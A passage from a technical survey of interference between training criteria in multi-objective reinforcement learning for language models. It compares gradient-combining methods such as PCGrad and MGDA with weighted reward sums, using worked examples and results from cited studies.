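According to Lin and colleagues, measuring the inner product token by token over all of a large model's weights takes too much computation. In *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured it for groups of tokens instead. Their model answers questions by alternating between reasoning and calls to a search tool. For each of 16 responses from Qwen2.5-3B, they computed one gradient from the reasoning tokens and another from the tool tokens. Gradients of the same type pointed in similar directions across responses, but the reasoning and tool gradients within a response were nearly at right angles.

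The fourth premise requires the two gradients to be perpendicular. When they are, a step along their sum improves each criterion as much as a separate step would. If the total step length is fixed and the gradients are equally long, each criterion makes 71% of the progress it would make alone, which slows training without undoing anything. Li and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the right angle, arguing that averaging two perpendicular gradients forces the model into a compromise that suits neither criterion.

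Their other evidence for interference comes from comparing accuracy after four kinds of training: none, on reasoning tokens only, on tool tokens only, and on both. They convert each accuracy to log-odds, $z$. Their equations reduce to an interaction of

$$\lambda = z_{\text{both}} - z_{\text{reasoning}} - z_{\text{tool}} + z_{\text{none}},$$

which was negative for most questions. A negative value doesn't mean that joint training did harm. Suppose accuracy is 20% before training, 50% after either kind of separate training and 70% after joint training. The two separate gains would add up to 80%, so $\lambda$ is about −0.54, even though joint training gave the best result. Both kinds of training may simply have fixed the same mistakes. The negative values were concentrated on questions that the model could answer after either kind of separate training, which fits that explanation.

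These measurements are the closest available test of the fourth premise, but they compare types of token under one reward. Tool calls also differ greatly from reasoning, and two sentences of ordinary prose may have more similar gradients. No known study has measured the angle between updates for two criteria, such as factuality and relevance, after localizing both rewards.

### Shared context

An update to an early span changes the text that later spans follow. Suppose the dough answer can open with a specific temperature or with "It depends on the flour", which is never false. The rest of the answer stays on topic 90% of the time after a specific temperature, but only 50% of the time after the vaguer opening.

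If factuality training raises the share of vague openings from 20% to 80%, the share of answers that stay on topic falls from 82% to 58%. This happens because the model now writes vague openings more often, and they are less likely to lead to an on-topic answer. Its behaviour after each kind of opening hasn't changed.

Standard multi-task networks do not have this problem, because no head takes another head's output as input. A language model would have it even with a separate output layer for each criterion or a separate model for each span, because the later span must still continue from the earlier one.

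Strict localization makes this form of interference harder to remove, because the opening receives none of the relevance reward. Pavlenko and colleagues' baseline for confidence reports doesn't solve the problem either, because which reports score well still depends on the solutions.

### Shared content

Whether to add a sentence is a single decision that affects several criteria. A sentence about salt might make the dough answer more complete, less relevant to the question and more likely to contain an error. The model makes this decision at one token, where it either starts the sentence or ends the response. That token affects all three criteria, so assigning credit more accurately can't separate them. The reward models in fine-grained RLHF conflicted over the same decision.

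Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained a summarization model on an equally weighted sum of three rewards: coverage (how much of a reference summary's wording the model's summary contained), faithfulness (how much of the model's wording appeared in the reference) and brevity. During training, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Summaries that short can easily be faithful but can't cover much, so faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794 while coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

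Coverage and faithfulness aren't incompatible in principle, since a copy of the reference would score 1 on both. But a model that can't write such a summary has to choose between including more content and risking fewer unfaithful statements. The brevity reward probably made the problem worse. It went to responses shorter than the average length so far in training, so the target fell as responses got shorter.

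A similar conflict arose in mathematics, where Lu and Jiang rewarded accuracy, clarity and brevity. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 53.5% accuracy with an average response of 505 tokens when they trained it for accuracy alone, and at 35.9% with an average of 113 tokens when they used all three rewards. Accuracy also fell after its peak in the accuracy-only run, but by less than half as much, so instability explains only part of the loss. Localizing the rewards would help little here, because brevity depends on the whole response and leaving out a step can shorten the response but make the answer wrong.

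Developers can sometimes ease such conflicts by changing the reward. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained a model on preference pairs that favoured brevity. Its performance on multi-step questions fell by nearly a third, because the shorter of two correct answers is usually less thorough. Reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on the type of task improved all four measures. The training method changed along with the reward, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a rule about when brevity matters addresses the conflict itself, which moving the brevity penalty to other tokens would not do.

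### Combining gradients instead of rewards

Gradient-level methods compute a separate gradient for each criterion and then combine these gradients into one update. PCGrad, the method that Yu and colleagues introduced as gradient surgery, acts only when two gradients conflict. It removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other:

$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2, \qquad \tilde g_2 = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1.$$

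The update is the sum of the two gradients. MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm that Sener and Koltun adapted to multi-task networks, instead uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. To first order, a small step in that direction improves every criterion, unless no direction does.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the directions that improve its criteria are $g_1 = (2, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their inner product is −2, so they conflict. The gain for each criterion, per unit of step size, is the inner product of its gradient with the update:

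| Rule | Update | Gain for criterion 1 | Gain for criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| PCGrad | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The plain sum does not improve criterion 2. PCGrad does, and MGDA improves both criteria equally. MGDA's gains are small because its update is short, and a larger step size would raise both. These methods need a separate gradient for each criterion, whereas a plain sum needs only one backward pass. They also address only conflicts in shared weights, not conflicts over content. For example, no update can make a four-word summary complete.

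### Whether they beat a weighted sum

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested several such methods on image classification and reinforcement learning. None consistently beat training on the plain sum of the losses with standard regularization and stabilization techniques. On pairs of superimposed digits, for example, the confidence intervals from ten runs overlapped for all the methods. Kurin and colleagues suggest that many of these methods work partly as regularizers, which would explain why ordinary regularization can replace them.

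*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) and *AutoScale* (2025) describe further studies in which weighted sums did as well as specialized methods or better. *AutoScale* also notes that good weights take a lot of computation to find, and that no choice of weights can produce some good compromises. For example, suppose three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two criteria. If the weights sum to 1, the balanced model always totals 0.4 and one of the others totals at least 0.5, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced model.

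In 2026, Lu and Jiang compared nine methods for training language models on several criteria, five that combined rewards and four that combined gradients. They counted a run as showing interference if one criterion fell clearly from its peak while another improved. In mathematics, 19 of 30 runs on three small models showed interference, including runs of a tenth method of their own. In all 19, the criterion that fell was accuracy.

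Interference depended more on the model than on the method. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell 0.14 from its peak with the weighted sum and 0.42 with MGDA. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the weighted sum showed interference. Many of these results come from single runs, so the method rankings are uncertain.

For instruction following, Lu and Jiang averaged three runs and also varied the fixed weights. "Helpfulness" in this test is only a word count that reaches its maximum at 150 words:

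| Method | Helpfulness | Constraints met | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Sum, 55% weight on helpfulness | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |

The last three methods adjust the criteria's weights during training. None of the gradient-level methods met more constraints than the equally weighted sum. A sum with more weight on helpfulness met more constraints than MGDA and nearly matched it on helpfulness and brevity, which supports Kurin and colleagues' argument.

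### Interference without conflicting gradients

Lu and Jiang also measured the angles between the criteria's gradients in mathematics. The cosines were mostly positive or zero and moved towards zero during training, so accuracy fell largely without the negative cosines that PCGrad corrects. Noise in the gradient estimates may hide some conflict, but the result suggests that the angle between gradients is a poor warning sign of lost accuracy.

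They propose another one. To first order, training on a combined score $s$ changes the average reward for criterion $m$ by

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\; \text{Cov}(r_m, s),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt. A criterion improves if the responses that score well overall also tend to score well on that criterion. The rule identified the decline in helpfulness in the instruction-following test, where the covariance was negative for 42% of prompts. It missed the fall in mathematical accuracy and the collapse in coverage, where negative values were rare. Lu and Jiang point out that the rule describes one small step and can't predict the outcome of hundreds.

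Their method raises a criterion's weight when a similar covariance is too low. In mathematics, it raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Changing the weights therefore shifted the balance between the two without removing the trade-off. The method also did not prevent the collapse in coverage.

In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from combining gradients. They trained Qwen3-4B to be useful and harmless, with a separate gradient for each criterion. Their method removes conflicts between the gradients, as PCGrad does, and also adjusts gradients that already agree. If one gradient is four times as long as the other, the method can move their contributions towards a ratio of 2 to 1, so that the longer one dominates less.

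| Rule for combining gradients | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| PCGrad | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| CAGrad | 5.183 | 6.626 |
| Aligned-MTL | 5.065 | 6.501 |
| ORPG without conflict removal | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

There were no conflicts during training for PCGrad to resolve, so it made the same updates as the plain sum, and their scores differ only by chance. CAGrad, which protects the criterion that would improve least, and Aligned-MTL, which rescales the gradients jointly, did no better. Balancing the gradients accounts for 93% of ORPG's improvement over the plain sum in usefulness and 78% in harmlessness.

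A weighted sum with well-chosen weights might capture part of that improvement, because the baseline in the table gives both gradients a weight of 1. The same two scoring models supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. The spread in usefulness between ORPG's three runs is only 0.0004, compared with 0.073 for the plain sum. ORPG's spread is surprisingly small for reinforcement learning, so a replication would be useful.

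*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reports that a variant of CAGrad, applied to preference losses instead of rewards, improved trade-offs in summarization and safety. The evidence on gradient-level methods is therefore mixed, and most of it concerns whole-response scores. It gives little reason to expect that adding PCGrad to localized rewards would help much, because the criteria's gradients seldom conflicted even without localization.

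### Separate adapters and merged models

Another approach is to train a separate copy of the model for each criterion and average the weights afterwards. In the honesty experiment by Shen and colleagues, such a merged model did nearly as well as a separate head. But merging mostly postpones the interference. If training for two criteria changes the weights by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the merged model improves on the first criterion by about

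$$\tfrac12\, g_1 \cdot \Delta_1 + \tfrac12\, g_1 \cdot \Delta_2.$$

When each change is a single gradient step, the second term is proportional to $g_1 \cdot g_2$, the same quantity that matters in joint training. After longer training the two may differ, since each copy has learned from its own responses.

Li and colleagues keep the weights for reasoning and tool use separate while the model generates text. They freeze the original network and add two adapters, small sets of trainable weights attached to its layers. Reasoning tokens use and train one adapter, and tool tokens the other. This separates more of the trainable weights than task heads do, because the heads in a multi-task network still share a trainable trunk.

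They report better results than joint training across thirteen benchmarks, close to those of two separate models, and attribute the gain to the separation rather than the extra weights. Since the gradients were already nearly perpendicular, the benefit may come from giving each type of token a full-sized step, or from interactions that build up over many updates.

The model can switch adapters for tool calls because every tool call begins with a marker. Factuality and harm have no such marker, so the model would have to identify which criterion applies to a word before generating it. A sentence subject to several criteria would also need several adapters at once.
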